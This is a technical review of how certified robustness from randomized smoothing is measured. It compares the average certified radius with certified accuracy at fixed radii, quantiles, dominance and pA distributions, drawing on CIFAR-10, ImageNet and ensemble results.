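Raising pA from 0.50 to 0.51 adds 0.025σ to the certified radius, while raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 adds 0.27σ, eleven times as much. Raising it from 0.10 to 0.49 adds nothing, because the formula gives no certificate when pA is below one half. Sun and colleagues conclude that ACR is far more sensitive to easy inputs, where pA is close to 1, than to hard ones, where pA is low.

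ACR counts an increase in radius from 2.3σ to 3.0σ the same as one from 0 to 0.7σ. This is by design, because an attacker has to cover distance, and pA is only used to calculate that distance. The main objection to equal weighting is that an input that is already safe benefits less from extra protection than an unprotected one. The strength of this objection depends on the use, but it is persuasive for Sun and colleagues' example of a face recognition system that has a high ACR and never learns some difficult faces.

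The objection applies less to the average prediction gaps that Petrov and colleagues used, because a radius computed from a Lipschitz constant grows only linearly with pA, as Delattre and colleagues point out.

### Training methods that raised ACR

Sun and colleagues evaluated several training methods on CIFAR-10. These are their results for σ = 0.5, with certified accuracy in per cent:

| Training method | ACR | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.75 |
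|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 0.562 | 68.7 | 45.7 | 23.7 | 4.8 |
| MACER | 0.680 | 64.7 | 49.5 | 34.0 | 12.0 |
| SmoothAdv | 0.684 | 65.3 | 49.9 | 33.7 | 12.9 |
| Consistency | 0.716 | 64.1 | 50.3 | 35.9 | 16.0 |
| SmoothMix | 0.738 | 60.6 | 49.3 | 37.6 | 20.5 |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3 | 50.5 | 38.5 | 20.6 |
| Sun and colleagues | 0.760 | 59.3 | 49.6 | 38.9 | 23.0 |

The last method's ACR is 35 per cent higher than that of noise training, but it leaves 41 per cent of images without a correct certified prediction, compared with 31 per cent for noise training. At all three noise levels tested, every other method had lower accuracy at radius 0 than noise training.

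They built their own method to show that concentrating on easy inputs can raise ACR. After an initial period of noise training, it discards training images with a low pA. It then trains more often on images with larger radii, and searches for noise of the same length that makes the network misclassify them, so that it can still learn from easy images. On CIFAR-10, the method discarded 9, 20 and 42 per cent of the training images at the three noise levels. On ImageNet, a version without the reweighting step achieved between 85 and 96 per cent of the ACR improvement of the best earlier method.

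Its lead on CIFAR-10 is clear only at σ = 1.0, where three independent runs averaged 0.843 against 0.815 for CAT-RS. At σ = 0.25 they averaged 0.561, just below CAT-RS's 0.562.

In experiments that applied each step separately at σ = 0.5, discarding hard images raised ACR from 0.525 to 0.627 and raised certified accuracy at every tabulated radius, including from 65.7 to 68.4 per cent at radius 0. Searching for difficult noise lowered accuracy at radius 0 to 63.4 per cent. So neglecting hard images in training didn't always hurt accuracy on the test set, and much of the drop in accuracy seems to come from the search for difficult noise.

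### Where ensembles gain

Since ACR is the area under the certified accuracy curve, one can break down a gain in ACR by radius. The first three rows below use CIFAR-10 results from Horváth and colleagues, and each compares an ensemble of ten networks with its strongest member. The last row uses results from Sun and colleagues to compare a single CAT-RS network with a noise-trained one. All rows use σ = 0.5, and the changes at each radius are in percentage points.

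| | ACR gain | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Share of ACR gain below radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, noise | 0.113 | +3.2 | +7.6 | +7.8 | +4.2 | about 60% |
| Ensemble, consistency | 0.048 | +1.8 | +0.6 | +2.6 | +3.8 | about 50% |
| Ensemble, SmoothAdv | 0.023 | −0.2 | −0.2 | +1.6 | +2.4 | about 30% |
| CAT-RS instead of noise | 0.195 | −6.4 | +4.8 | +14.8 | +17.7 | about 25% |

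The largest ensemble gain came from noise-trained networks. Ensembling them helped at every tabulated radius, and a net 16 of the 500 test images went from wrong or undecided to correct, so this is not the kind of gain that Sun and colleagues criticise. The smaller SmoothAdv gain came mostly from large radii.

On ImageNet, the SmoothAdv ensemble gained robustness on easy inputs but lost it on hard ones. Its ACR rose by 5 per cent, but its certified accuracy fell by 2.0 points at radius 0 and 2.6 points at radius 0.5, a net loss of 10 and 13 images respectively. Horváth and colleagues explain that the three members were trained against attacks of different strengths, and that when members differ greatly at some radii, the ensemble can perform worse than its strongest member.

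According to their abstract, ensembling substantially increases the radii of inputs near the decision boundary. The curves can't confirm this because they don't show which inputs' radii increased. In their model of normally distributed margins, ensembling multiplies every radius by the same factor, so easy inputs gain more in absolute terms. With a factor of 1.35, an input at pA = 0.60 gains 0.09σ, while one at pA = 0.95 gains 0.58σ. ACR would then rise mainly because of easy inputs, even though every radius grew by the same proportion.

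### Equal means and opposite tails

In this invented example, two classifiers predict every input correctly and have the same mean certified radius. Inputs 1 and 2 are photographs taken at night.

| | Classifier 1 | Classifier 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | +0.3 |
| Input 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Input 3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Input 4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Input 5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | +0.3 |
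| Mean | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Certified accuracy at 0.3 | 80% | 100% | +20 points |
| Certified accuracy at 0.5 | 80% | 20% | −60 points |
| Certified accuracy at 0.7 | 0% | 20% | +20 points |
| Mean for night photographs | 0.35 | 0.40 | +0.05 |

Classifier 1 has one badly protected input, and classifier 2 has one exceptionally well protected input. Their certified accuracy curves cross twice, so which classifier is better depends on the size of the attack.

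Real ensembles can differ in the same way. On MNIST with σ = 0.5, a geometric-median ensemble by Sadig and colleagues had higher certified accuracy at radius 1.0 than their weighted ensemble with varied training noise (85 against 75 per cent), but lower certified accuracy at radius 1.75 (25 against 43 per cent). The areas under the two certified-accuracy curves up to radius 1.75 differ by only about 4 per cent.

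A low quantile describes the badly protected inputs directly. The lowest fifth of radii is 0.1 for classifier 1 and 0.4 for classifier 2. With real classifiers, one has to choose the quantile carefully, because mistakes count as a radius of zero. In Sun and colleagues' comparison at σ = 0.5, every network was wrong or undecided on at least 31 per cent of images, so the lowest tenth of radii is zero for all of them. At the 40th percentile, noise training gives a radius of about 0.2, while the method with the highest ACR gives zero.

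Results for the worst subgroup can expose failures concentrated in one kind of input. The constant classifier has zero certified accuracy on nine of its ten classes, whatever its ACR. But a CIFAR-10 test with 500 images has only about 50 per class, so a class's certified accuracy, if near one half, is uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way.

Dominance is the strictest of these comparisons between curves, since it requires one classifier's certified accuracy to be at least as high as the other's at every radius. It requires no choice of threshold, but it often leaves two classifiers unranked. The ensembles of ten noise-trained networks beat their strongest member at all three noise levels, at every tabulated radius where either could certify any inputs, which is stronger evidence than their gains in ACR.

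An ensemble can dominate a member and still be less robust at some inputs. For example, if the member has radii of 0.3 and 0.8 at two inputs and the ensemble has 0.9 and 0.4, the ensemble's curve is never below the member's, but its radius at the second input is half the member's. Of the summaries here, only paired differences, which subtract one classifier's radius from the other's at the same input, reveal such losses. In the table, they show that classifier 1 is more robust at three of the five inputs.

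### The distribution of pA

Sun and colleagues propose two replacements for ACR. They recommend the highest certified accuracy at each radius across all noise levels when studies use the same number of noisy copies and the same confidence level. When these settings vary, they recommend the distribution of pA across test inputs. pA is the share of an input's noisy copies that the base classifier labels correctly, estimated from many copies.

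Anyone with this distribution can calculate certified accuracy for fewer copies without running the network again. If a device can process only 100 copies, with σ = 1 and a 1 per cent chance of error, an input needs a pA of at least 0.81 to be certified at a radius of 0.5. For Sun and colleagues' own network, 31.6 per cent of test images meet this condition, so that is the expected certified accuracy. It was 36.5 per cent with 100,000 copies and a stricter 0.1 per cent chance of error.

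By this standard, one model is better than another only if, at every threshold from 0.5 upwards, it has a larger share of inputs with pA above that threshold. Noise training was the best method at thresholds between 0.5 and about 0.65 at all three noise levels, so no other method beat it across the whole range.

Seferis and colleagues write ACR as an integral of the radius over the distribution of pA, so ACR can be computed from the distribution but doesn't determine it. At a fixed noise level, each radius corresponds to one value of pA, so the distribution contains the same information as the usual certified accuracy curve. The distribution doesn't identify inputs, so it can't show whether an ensemble is less robust than its best member at each input.

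### The case for averages

Critics of ACR overlook that dividing it by the largest radius the method can certify gives the certified accuracy averaged over all attack sizes up to that radius. At σ = 0.5 the largest radius is about 1.9, so ACRs of 0.562 and 0.760 correspond to averages of 29 and 40 per cent. This average is sensible if attacks of every size in the range are equally likely. But if attackers are limited to changes of 0.25, noise training is better, with a certified accuracy of 57.6 per cent against 54.8.

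An average over inputs also suits a system whose inputs come from a known, stable distribution. The smallest radius is a poor substitute because a single worst input doesn't describe such a system. Giraudon and colleagues point out that even a perfect classifier must have some inputs arbitrarily close to a boundary between classes, so one shouldn't expect equal radii everywhere.

Averages also vary less between random seeds than accuracy at a single radius does. For Horváth and colleagues' noise-trained networks, the standard deviation of certified accuracy at radius 0.75 was about 3 per cent of the mean, compared with 1 per cent for ACR. This stability helps when testing takes a lot of computation. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying 50,000 ImageNet images with 100,000 noisy copies each takes more than 1,500 GPU hours.

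### Reporting in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers often report certified accuracy at several radii, but some still use averages. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025), which adapts the noise level to each input, evaluates its method at both small and large radii and reports that it beats similar earlier methods at most radii, but not all. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* gives certified error at chosen radii. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses the average certified radius to analyse what is lost by taking fewer noisy copies.

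The critique is probably not the reason papers report results by radius. Certified accuracy at a radius goes back to Cohen and colleagues' work in 2019, and four of the 13 papers in the survey already did without ACR. Averages can also affect results less visibly. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* uses three separate measures, and its "ACR" stands for absolute certified accuracy, a value at one radius. But for each method it chooses the noise level that maximises the area under the certified accuracy curve or minimises the mean error, so it still uses an average to select which version of each method readers see.
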